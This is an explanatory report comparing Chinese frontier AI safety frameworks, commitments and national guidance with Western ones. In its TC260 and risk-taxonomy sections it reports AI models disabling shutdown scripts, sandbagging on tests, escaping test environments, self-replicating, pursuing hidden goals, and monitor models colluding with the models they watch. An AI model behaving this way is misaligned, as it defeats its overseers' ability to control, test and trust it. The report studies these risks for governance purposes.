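# Frontier AI risk management frameworks from Shanghai AI Lab and Chinese AI companies

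## Who publishes these frameworks and what they are for

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models, and when it will hold a model back. The best-known ones come from American companies. The main Chinese example is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (the Shanghai framework). Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published it in July 2025 and released version 2.0 in July 2026. In November 2026, Concordia AI and the AI company Zhipu (Z.ai) added a companion for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

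"Frontier" AI means general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Because that boundary moves as models improve, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the term by capability alone and sets no fixed number of parameters or amount of computing power. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) use a narrower scope for open models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They cover only those whose abilities in dangerous fields approach or match the frontier, because they do not want to burden everyone else who shares a model.

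These frameworks address rare but very large risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that people can no longer shut down. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for an AI catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. Developers usually have other policies for everyday harms. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes a safety framework as an addition to those policies, with the distinct purpose of preparing for abilities that no model has yet.

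### The risk management cycle

The Shanghai framework has six stages: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. These stages come from ordinary risk management, which has international standards. The open-weight companion uses the same six stages.

Suppose a company is training a model that writes software unusually well. It first has to identify the risks by working out who could do what with the model. For example, a criminal group could use it to break into the computers that run a power grid. The company then sets thresholds, deciding in advance which outcomes it will not accept. The Shanghai framework has red lines for outcomes that are never acceptable and yellow lines for early warning signs. The company then analyzes the risks by collecting evidence on how close the model is to its thresholds. It does this before training, in tests before release,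 and by monitoring what users do after release.

In the evaluation stage, which comes after analysis, the company compares the evidence with the thresholds and puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone, each with its own rule on release. AI researchers also call the tests themselves "evaluations", but in the six-stage cycle the tests are part of analysis.

If the risk is too high, the company moves to mitigation. It might filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or restrict who can use it. The company then evaluates the risk again and repeats these steps until the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards, is acceptable. Governance makes the other five stages happen by setting who signs off on a release, what the company publishes, and who outside the company can check its work.

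The order matters most at the second stage, because a developer who picks a threshold after seeing the test results can always set it just above them. A model that was safe as a chatbot may be less safe once it can operate other software, so Tse and colleagues want developers to test again after any material change to a model's training data, training methods, architecture, available tools or method of release.

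### Where safety frameworks came from

METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023 and that Anthropic published the first company policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. OpenAI followed before the end of the year with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind later published a Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such documents, and four more joined them afterwards.

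By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. None of them is Chinese. The number had more than doubled during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of scientists. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve in September 2026, so growth seems to have stalled.

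These frameworks differ in what they contain. METR found that only nine of the twelve set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use, but only eight give conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

They also began as purely voluntary documents, but some no longer are. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Companies that sign a European Union code of practice commit to maintaining a framework, and signing is a way to show compliance with the AI Act.

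### The Chinese institutions

Shanghai AI Lab both builds models and tests other developers' models. Zhang and colleagues call it a nonprofit, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls it "state-backed", which a nonprofit can be. Its models include SafeWork-R1, which handles text and images and was trained with safety as an explicit goal. The Shanghai framework grew out of an idea from the Lab's director, Zhou Bowen. In 2024 he proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in proportion to capability (a graph of one against the other would follow the diagonal), and suggested yellow and red lines as a way to keep to it.

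Concordia AI calls itself an independent social enterprise. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, is the first-named contributor to the open-weight framework. Its work includes advising, convening and testing, and it runs a platform that monitors risks from frontier models. Much of what English-language readers know about AI safety in China comes from its publications. Its *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference describes the launch of the Shanghai framework in detail. That account is well informed, but Concordia AI co-wrote the framework.

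Zhipu grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. GLM-4.7, one of the models in Shanghai AI Lab's second test report, has 358 billion parameters and open weights. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. It releases the weights of many of them but withholds others, including those of Qwen3-max, which has more than a trillion parameters.

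DeepSeek is a Chinese developer best known for V3, a general model, and R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Both have open weights, and Shanghai AI Lab tested both in its first round.

All three companies build models relevant to these risks. None had published its own safety framework by June 3, 2026, the evidence cutoff for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit.

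### The documents, in order

Five documents make up the Chinese series. Three of them give recommendations to developers, and the other two report test results.

| Date | Document | Who wrote it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Shanghai framework 1.0 | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Template for developers |
| July 2025 | First test report | Shanghai AI Lab, with help from Concordia AI staff | Results for 18 models in seven risk areas |
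| February 2026 | Second test report, v1.5 | Shanghai AI Lab | Results for 13 newer models, with five risk areas updated |
| July 2026 | Shanghai framework 2.0 | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Template for developers |
| November 2026 | Open-weight framework | Concordia AI and Zhipu | Template for developers of open-weight models, companion to 2.0 |

The test reports are easy to mistake for the framework because they share its name, with "in Practice" added. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) was the first, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote a sequel with the same title. Both apply the framework's ideas to existing models, all from other developers, and neither commits those developers to anything. When the Lab tests a Qwen model, the results are evidence about the model, not about what Alibaba would do if they were bad.

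The Lab's project page, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists the second test report as F1.5, though that name sounds like a revision of the rules.

The AI Safety Governance Framework, a separate document with a similar name, is non-binding national guidance from TC260, a Chinese standards committee. Version 1.0 came out in September 2024, and version 2.0 followed on September 15, 2025 (Lin, 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*). Version 3.0 appears in the September 2026 issues of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. "Framework 2.0" can therefore mean either the government-backed guidance of 2025 or the Shanghai framework of 2026. Tse and colleagues use it for the Shanghai framework.

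### A template is not a promise

The table doesn't include a company policy, a document in which a developer binds itself. Most comparisons between Chinese and Western frameworks are flawed because they treat a Chinese template as if it served the same purpose as a Western policy.

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes that "we do not deploy" models above a certain capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. This is a commitment, so outsiders can later check whether OpenAI kept it. The open-weight framework instead makes recommendations, typically in sentences that begin "developers should" or "we recommend that AI developers", and a developer that does otherwise has not broken a commitment. The Shanghai framework also makes recommendations. Concordia AI presents it as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models, and Zhang and colleagues present it as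 an exemplar for them to adopt.

Western templates exist too. METR, which helped start the genre, released its *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) into the public domain in August 2025. It is written from the perspective of a "hypothetical frontier AI developer" and has blanks for a real one to fill in. On its *Published company policies* page, METR calls its example drafts illustrative only, which is a more modest claim than the Shanghai framework makes. Still, as a type of document, METR's template is the Shanghai framework's closest Western equivalent. The counterpart to OpenAI's policy would be a framework that Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek had adopted for itself.

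Two cases are harder to classify as either industry guidance or company policy. Shanghai AI Lab builds models, so it could follow its own template, and AI Frontiers describes the framework as the Lab's "own risk mitigation strategy". That seems to stretch the text. A guideline for developers in general can cover the Lab's models, but it becomes the Lab's policy only if the Lab says it will hold back its own releases on these terms. Zhipu helped write the open-weight framework, which suggests that at least one large developer finds the recommendations workable, though helping to write advice for an industry is a smaller step than adopting it.

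A template can still be stricter than a company's own framework, because its writers have no product launch to delay. It can also cover stages that a company would rather leave vague. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require frontier developers to maintain safety policies, and a domestic template would make such a rule easier for regulators to write.

A company policy is also less firm than it looks, because the company can rewrite it. Anthropic's policy has gone from version 1.0 to 3.4 since September 2023. Zhu compared successive versions of company frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. On a strict count, 64% of the material changes did not show up clearly in the company's own account of the revision. Still, Zhu could measure this weakening only because the companies had made commitments. For a template, the first question is whether any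 developer has adopted it.

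## What Chinese developers have been asked to publish

No developer has to adopt the Shanghai framework, so what Chinese companies owe the public is better judged by the commitments some of them have signed and the guidance their government has issued. Only the commitments from the May 2024 international summit in Seoul require companies to publish a safety framework, and only three Chinese companies have signed them. The commitments from a Chinese industry association in December 2024 and the guidance from the standards committee TC260 do not include this requirement.

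### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signatories (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). According to Singer (*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, 2025), the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. He thinks their absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest.

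The text has eight numbered paragraphs. The full wording is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents. A signatory promises to:

- publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next AI summit, in France;
- set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable unless the company adequately mitigates them, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations;
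- go on developing or deploying a model only if it assesses that the residual risk would stay below those thresholds;
- in the extreme case, neither develop nor deploy the model at all, if no safeguards can keep the risk below the thresholds.

Under the Seoul commitments, companies may define a threshold by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to check whether a model has crossed it. A company could therefore use capability thresholds, as most Western companies do, or red and yellow lines like those in the Shanghai framework. If Zhipu adopted the Shanghai framework as its own policy and filled in the details, it would probably have done what it promised in Seoul, though late.

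Other paragraphs require a company to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training, and to assign roles and resources. The company must also explain publicly how it is carrying out the commitments, though it may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. It should still share those details with trusted bodies, including its home government as appropriate. A Chinese signatory such as Zhipu can therefore meet this commitment by sharing them with Beijing, without sharing them abroad.

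Nobody enforces these commitments. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models stay below them. A signatory can also change its approach if it publicly explains the change. This condition matters because Zhu found many material changes that companies' own revision notes did not clearly show. Still, outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework by the deadline.

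The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) asked signatories to publish a framework by the Paris AI Action Summit, which opened on February 10, 2025. On February 7, British officials added more signatories. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported a significant increase in Chinese names. The new Chinese signatories were 01.AI and MiniMax, which is backed by Alibaba and Tencent. Read literally, the deadline left them one weekend to publish a framework. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek is on the list.

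### The Industry Alliance commitments

Most Chinese developers made their commitments in China instead. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, published its AI Safety Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, led the drafting. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek. Singer counts sixteen of them as new to such commitments; the other, Zhipu, had already signed in Seoul. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety practice in industry.

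Alibaba probably signed too, but the evidence is indirect. CAICT thanks the company for its help with the 2026 report and uses Alibaba's risk management as an example for others.

A voluntary pledge to the ministry-backed AIIA may carry more weight in China than it appears to, because it may give companies an early look at rules they will later have to follow. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups wrote recommendations and a self-discipline pledge for the industry. Singer traces China's later binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to that work.

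The December text has six headings: risk management, model safety, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and frontier safety research. On July 26, 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several partners presented a revision under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and new wording on frontier risks.

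In the sixth commitment, companies promise to assess the abuse of AI systems "in frontier fields" and to prevent their abuse "in high-risk scenarios". The text does not specify the fields or the scenarios. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are obvious candidates, but a signatory could choose others. The commitment covers only abuse, meaning harm that people do with a model. It would not apply if a model evaded its developer's control without anyone's help, though the general promise of risk management in the first commitment might.

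It is also unclear how many companies the revision binds. CnAISDA's members launched it, and CAICT promised in its announcement to work with the signatories to implement it through disclosure and testing. But the eighteen companies that reported on their practices in July 2025 used the six headings of the December text, and CAICT's count of 22 signatories also refers to that text.

Shanghai AI Lab was one of the partners that presented the revised industry commitments, so it was involved in both that document and the Shanghai framework. The commitments have signatories, which the framework lacks, but only the framework sets red lines.

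### The Seoul and Chinese texts side by side

The table uses the July 2025 version of the Chinese commitments, because it is the more demanding of the two.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Required before the 2025 summit in France | No such duty |
| Thresholds | Define when severe risk becomes intolerable, explain the choice and give examples | Define "realistic" risk baselines |
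| Condition for going ahead | The company must assess residual risk as below its thresholds | None |
| Duty to halt | Neither develop nor deploy if safeguards cannot keep risk below the thresholds | None |
| Testing | Assess risk across the life cycle; internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before each release or update, with priority for general abilities and for uses such as healthcare, finance and law |
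| Responsibility inside the company | Assign roles and sufficient resources | Appoint a safety leader and a specialised team |
| Public information | Report on how the company implements the commitments; state capabilities and limits | Disclose safety practices, functions, limits and possible risks |
| Outside scrutiny | Explain what part outsiders play in judging the framework and the company's adherence to it | Accept the oversight of stakeholders in general |
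| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Protect training data, user data and infrastructure; run penetration tests; prepare for incidents |
| Open-source release | No specific duty | Take "appropriate" safety measures |

(Red-teaming means attacking one's own model, as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses.)

The word "baselines" is the closest the Chinese text comes to a threshold, and it can be read in two ways. In computer security, a baseline is usually a minimum standard of protection that every system has to meet. CAICT uses the word in roughly this way when it advises companies to set a safety baseline at the design stage, with common standards for admission. Read this way, a baseline differs from a Seoul threshold, which sets a maximum level of risk. But the Chinese phrase refers to risk, so a company could also take it to mean the highest level of risk it will accept.

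Even on the generous reading, the Chinese text sets no consequence for a model that crosses the company's baseline. It does not bar the company from proceeding, and it never requires the company to stop. The company also does not have to disclose its baseline, so it could keep all seven commitments without revealing what kind of model it would refuse to release.

Singer suggests that the Chinese government left out red lines because they could have looked too restrictive when it wanted to show that it was embracing AI. It was still worried about the effects of a crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. A simpler explanation is that the drafters had ordinary commercial products in mind. Their testing clause lists industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, where people usually worry more about wrong answers than about catastrophes.

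The Chinese text is stronger in some places. It has much more on data and infrastructure, and it includes a clause on open-source releases, which is relevant to companies like DeepSeek that release their weights. The Seoul commitments cover the protection of "unreleased" weights and have no separate rule for a company that plans to release them. But the Seoul thresholds also apply to open-weight models, so a signatory would have to judge the risk of an open release against those thresholds. The Chinese text does not specify which measures are "appropriate".

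### What the national guidance covers

TC260 writes its guidance under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence over AI policy. The guidance covers far more than the severe risks that company safety frameworks address. Version 2.0 lists nearly thirty risks, including false information, job losses and emotional dependence on chatbots.

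The guidance on loss of control has moved from speculation to reported incidents in two years. In version 1.0, TC260 could not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Version 2.0 added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) cites reports of models disabling shutdown scripts, deliberately performing worse when they recognised a test, and breaking out of a test environment into real outside systems. Its preface adds a warning about AI that improves itself at an accelerating pace.

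The remedies are more modest. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), version 2.0 calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages and for developers to have "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Such a switch is useless if the model has already disabled it, a behaviour that TC260 cites a year later. In version 3.0, TC260 also wants work on shared international norms for catastrophic risks, which suggests that it considers the question of what counts as unacceptable still open.

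The fullest discussion of weapons is in version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer say its passage on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern AI systems inevitably absorb knowledge with military uses during training. TC260 also calls this danger a "loss of control", but here it means control over the knowledge, not over the AI. The drafters fear that terrorists could obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. One of their countermeasures is to keep sensitive material out of the training data, but that alone would not stop a model from retrieving a document that contains it.

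Version 3.0 discusses cyber weapons at length. TC260 warns that an attacker can now carry out a complex attack by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) may start an attack to achieve a legitimate goal.

Open-source models are awkward for TC260 because Chinese companies are among the main suppliers and the government has generally supported them. According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The drafters worried that flaws in a base model would spread to everything people build on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train malicious models. They called for stronger assessment of how flaws spread, a response Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

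Version 3.0 is more exact about the problem, stating that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms and that the developer cannot repair every copy afterwards. In the same paragraph, TC260 criticises closed models for having safety rules that are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit, so the guidance doesn't treat closed release as the safe default.

### What the guidance requires, and what the law requires

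None of the three versions is legally binding. However, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the law scholar Wen Yuheng, in an interview, called version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee companies. A company that ignores it may therefore have a harder time with its regulator.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 asks companies to build safety into every step from design to retirement. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, quotes an official researcher who describes three layers of checks: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. That goes further than the Seoul commitments, which leave the use of outside evaluators largely to the company. But the three layers don't include a duty for companies to publish their own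 risk management frameworks.

Parts of the guidance may become binding later. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn it into mandatory standards much faster than the United States would with similar guidance. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft map of the technical standards needed to implement it. Standards for labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.

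The grading system in version 2.0 is based on how intelligent an AI system is, what people use it for, and at what scale. A standard based on these factors could require stronger safeguards for a hospital system than for a toy. It would be less suited to a safety framework, which has to govern whether a developer releases a general-purpose model before anyone knows what people will do with it.

No Chinese rule appears to require a company to publish a safety framework. CAICT describes a regulatory system of algorithm filings, safety assessments and enforcement campaigns. A company completes an assessment and a filing before it launches a generative AI service, but it reports to the state rather than the public. Sheehan and Singer point out that the main concern behind China's binding AI rules has been politically sensitive content. A developer may have to show a regulator how its chatbot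 handles forbidden topics, but it doesn't have to tell anyone what level of help with a pathogen it would consider unacceptable.

The rules for agents became more specific in May 2026, when the internet regulator and other authorities issued joint guidelines requiring developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. The Straits Times also reports that Chinese standards allow developers to commission third-party safety assessments, and that the government is studying broader AI legislation. Such a law could introduce a duty to publish.

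The European Union and California have gone further. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. In the central commitment of the accompanying code of practice, finished in July 2025, signatories promise to adopt a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" (quoted in METR, 2025), a standard the Code sets above ordinary best practice. Signatories give the framework to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Code is therefore stricter than the Seoul commitments about what a framework contains, but it requires less publication.

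Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act is binding. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A Chinese developer could therefore be required to give the Commission an account of its severe risks that it is not required to publish in China.

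California's SB 53 is the closest law to the Seoul duty to publish. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework, and disclose any material change to it, with their reasons, within 30 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The law is weaker than the Seoul commitments on halting because it does not set a level of danger at which a company must stop, but a company that writes such a level into its own framework must respect it.

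SB 53 faces federal opposition. The *AI Governance Handbook* lists it among the binding state laws, and also records a December 2025 executive order against state laws that obstruct federal AI policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but it can lead to lawsuits against one.

Such laws also affect how companies write their documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has chapters on systemic risk identification, analysis and "acceptance determination", which are the steps of the EU Code. It also has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. EU law now gives companies a legal reason to document these steps and tiers, but a Chinese company that sells only in China has no equivalent reason.

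### Have the promises converged?

In January 2025, Singer argued, with good reason, that Chinese companies were converging with Western ones on AI promises. The Industry Alliance text and the Seoul text both contain promises to red-team models, be open about the models' abilities and limits, and set up internal structures for safety. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concluded that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. He also saw a pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an idea shortly before joining the international one. In 2023, for example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first international AI safety summit.

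Later events partly support him. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul list ten days after his article appeared, and the July 2025 revision added language on misuse of frontier AI. CAICT now advises companies to decide how much frontier risk they will accept. It gives OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an example, including its rule that only models rated medium risk or below may be deployed. (CAICT cites the second version of that framework, but the rule comes from the first.) CAICT, which led the drafting of the Chinese commitments, therefore recommends thresholds that restrict deployment but does not yet require signatories to set them.

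The specific obligations in each text weaken the case for convergence. Both include red-teaming, but the Seoul companies promised to look for "severe and novel threats", while the Chinese clause prioritizes reliability in everyday uses. A Chinese signatory could keep its promise on testing by checking thoroughly for bad medical advice, without testing for biological weapons risks. Both texts also include transparency, but Seoul signatories must report on how they apply their thresholds, while Chinese signatories have no thresholds to report on.

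CAICT describes the Seoul commitments as a promise to develop and deploy frontier models responsibly and to complete specified tests before release. This description leaves out the thresholds and the duty to halt. Without these, the Seoul commitments would be close to equivalent to the Chinese ones. Singer, who argues for convergence, nevertheless notes that red lines, and what companies do on reaching them, are the core of the Seoul text, and that the Chinese text has a different emphasis.

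Chinese and Western approaches have therefore converged on which subjects to cover, but much less on what developers must do. TC260's concerns about loss of control in 2026 are close to those of Western developers, but its guidance isn't binding, and the industry commitments don't mention loss of control. The gap on publication has widened since Singer wrote, because safety frameworks now have legal backing in California and the EU, while in China the duty to publish one still rests on pledges signed by Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

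## Naming the risks

Risk identification, the first step of the cycle, determines which risks every later step covers. If a developer leaves a risk off its list, it will not set a threshold for that risk, test for it or build safeguards against it.

Tse and colleagues describe this step as finding, recognising and describing risks, and refer developers to IEC/ISO 31010, an international standard on risk assessment. The standard covers evidence reviews and systematic expert reviews, and assessors using it should consider human and organisational factors. For general-purpose AI, the most established methods are taxonomies, which group known risks by type, and threat modelling, which means working out who or what could cause harm and how.

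The Shanghai framework uses both a risk taxonomy and threat modelling. The taxonomy divides risks into misuse, accident, loss of control and systemic risk. The threat modelling, called E-T-C analysis, describes a threat by the deployment environment, the threat source and the capability that makes the threat possible.

One capability, such as writing software unusually well, can lead to all four kinds of risk. If a criminal group uses a model with this capability to break into a power company's network, that is misuse. If an engineer at the company lets it update the control software and it makes a mistake that blacks out a city, that is an accident. If it keeps working around attempts to shut it down, the company has lost control of it. And if hundreds of power companies use similar models that all react to a fault in the same way, the resulting failure is systemic, because no single model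 caused it.

### The four categories and the risks under them

Shanghai AI Lab drew the seven risk areas in its July 2025 test report from version 1.0 of the framework. It focused on risks that could threaten public health, national security or social stability, because they might escalate quickly and do severe harm on an unprecedented scale.

Misuse is harm that people do with a model. It includes cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and persuasion and manipulation. In cyber offence, one of the Lab's concerns is a model that can analyse a weakness and write a working attack on it without help. In biology, the Lab looks at whether a model has dangerous knowledge and whether it can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, since such help could make a complex weapon much easier to develop.

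The Lab defines persuasion and manipulation as causing a significant shift in the opinion of a person or another model through dialogue, especially by hidden or unfair means and often against the target's interests. The words "especially" and "often" make the definition broad enough to include a model that changes someone's mind with honest arguments.

Loss of control covers harm that originates in the model's own behaviour. The Lab has three areas here:

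- Strategic deception and scheming includes dishonesty, where a model makes statements that contradict its own internal beliefs so that a person will accept them. It also includes sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in a test to hide what it can do.
- Self-replication means that an AI agent installs a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision.
- Uncontrolled AI research and development sounds like a model that does AI research unsupervised. The Lab's short definition describes something else: a model that appears to pursue the goal its developers set, while secretly optimising for a different one.

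The Lab classifies collusion between AI agents as a systemic risk. Its example is a group of agents working together to defraud people, for instance by impersonating someone. The Lab did not place any model in a green, yellow or red zone for collusion, because it considers a model's capability not enough to judge this risk.

None of the seven areas covers accidents, but Tse and colleagues give two examples of accidental risks. Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data) can unintentionally weaken the model's safety training, even when the data are harmless. The second example is the spread of flaws from a popular base model, which also concerns TC260. This spread could equally be classed as a systemic risk, because many products could fail together.

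The framework seems to treat its four risk categories differently, so the boundaries between them matter. The areas with red lines come mainly from misuse and loss of control.

### What changed in version 2.0

Version 2.0 keeps the four categories. Tse and colleagues adapt its misuse and accident risks to open-weight models and leave out its loss-of-control and systemic risks, for reasons specific to open release. The list of areas with red lines appears to have changed. When Concordia AI announced version 1.0, it described red lines and early warning signs for all seven areas in the test report. For version 2.0, Tse and colleagues list five: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical safety, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

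Chemical risks are now separate from biological ones, which makes sense because the two need different expertise and tests. The longer name for persuasion also fixes part of the problem with the Lab's definition, because "large-scale" and "harmful" would exclude a model that persuades one person to see a doctor.

Deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research no longer appear as separate areas. The description may have changed more than the substance, since a single loss-of-control heading can still contain a red line for each. Concordia AI's 2025 list also matches the test report item by item, so the list may reflect what the Lab chose to test more than how version 1.0 was organised.

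Collusion is missing from the newer list. Shanghai AI Lab also left it out of the second round of tests in February 2026, but that round omitted biology and chemistry too, so the omission is weak evidence that the Lab has stopped worrying about collusion. If version 2.0 has no red line for collusion, it gives developers a systemic risk category but no systemic outcome that would require them to stop.

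### How the list compares with Western ones

The EU Code of Practice requires every signatory to always consider four risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares the Code with five company frameworks. The four are loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

The table compares these with the Shanghai framework and four company frameworks. The Anthropic column shows version 2.2 of the company's policy, from May 2025. The Institute used that version, which Anthropic has since replaced. The columns for OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow a summary by Future AGI, an AI software company. The last column comes from Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*.

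| Risk | Shanghai 2.0 | EU Code | Anthropic 2.2 | OpenAI v2 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Meta v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Red lines | Always considered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No red line listed | Always considered | Yes | Research category only | Yes | No |
| Cyber attacks | Red lines | Always considered | Under investigation, no threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
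| Loss of control | Red lines | Always considered | Partly, through AI research ability | Self-improvement; replication and sandbagging as research categories | Resistance to shutdown; AI research ability | Yes |
| Large-scale persuasion or manipulation | Red lines | Always considered | No | No | Yes | No |
| Accidents | Category, no red line listed | Only if the developer identifies them | No | No | No | No |
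| Collusion between AI agents | Under systemic risk in 1.0; no red line listed in 2.0 | Only if the developer identifies it | No | No | No | No |

"Systemic risk" means different things in the EU Code and the Shanghai framework. In the EU Code, the term covers all severe risks from the most capable models, including biological weapons. In the Shanghai framework, it is one of four categories, and biological weapons come under another, misuse.

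All six documents cover biological and chemical weapons, and all address cyber attacks and loss of control to at least some extent. The agreement on loss of control is recent. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and Meta argued that this focus would let it protect national security while promoting innovation. Version 2 added loss of control.

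The agreement is also less exact than it appears in the table. OpenAI's "self-improvement" and Google DeepMind's "ML R&D" concern how much a model could speed up the development of better models, while the Lab's definition of uncontrolled AI research concerns a hidden goal. A model could be excellent at research without having a hidden goal, or the reverse, so a developer that tested for one would learn little about the other.

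Some Chinese scientists worry about AI self-improvement. At the 2025 World AI Conference, Zheng Nanning warned that an AI in charge of its own training would develop faster and might go beyond what people can predict or control, according to Concordia AI. Zheng is a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University and had briefed the Politburo on AI that April.

The Western lists differ most on persuasion. The EU Code and Google DeepMind include it, while Anthropic's version 2.2 and Meta do not. OpenAI covers it only in its Frontier Governance Framework, not in its Preparedness Framework. The Shanghai framework is therefore closer to European regulation on this point than to most of the American companies. There may also be a domestic reason for including persuasion, since Chinese regulators have long paid close attention to anything that could move public opinion.

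Only the Shanghai framework has a category for accidents. Western companies can reply that ordinary product testing already deals with mistakes, and that safety frameworks, in the Frontier Model Forum's view, only supplement it. That is a good answer for a chatbot that gives a wrong dosage, but a weaker one for a model that runs part of a power grid, where a mistake could do as much damage as an attack.

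Collusion is hard to address in any framework written for a single developer. If agents built by three companies defraud someone together, no company could have found the problem by testing only its own model. But collusion can also happen inside one company. Developers increasingly use one model to monitor another, and if the two colluded, the safeguard would fail without anyone noticing. A developer could test for this, but the Lab's example of fraud doesn't cover it.

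### The missing nuclear risks

Nuclear and radiological weapons are not among the seven areas of 2025 or the five areas with red lines in version 2.0. This is not unusual, since Meta also omits them and OpenAI includes them only as a research category. But the Shanghai framework's list of weapons is narrower than that of the EU Code or Google DeepMind.

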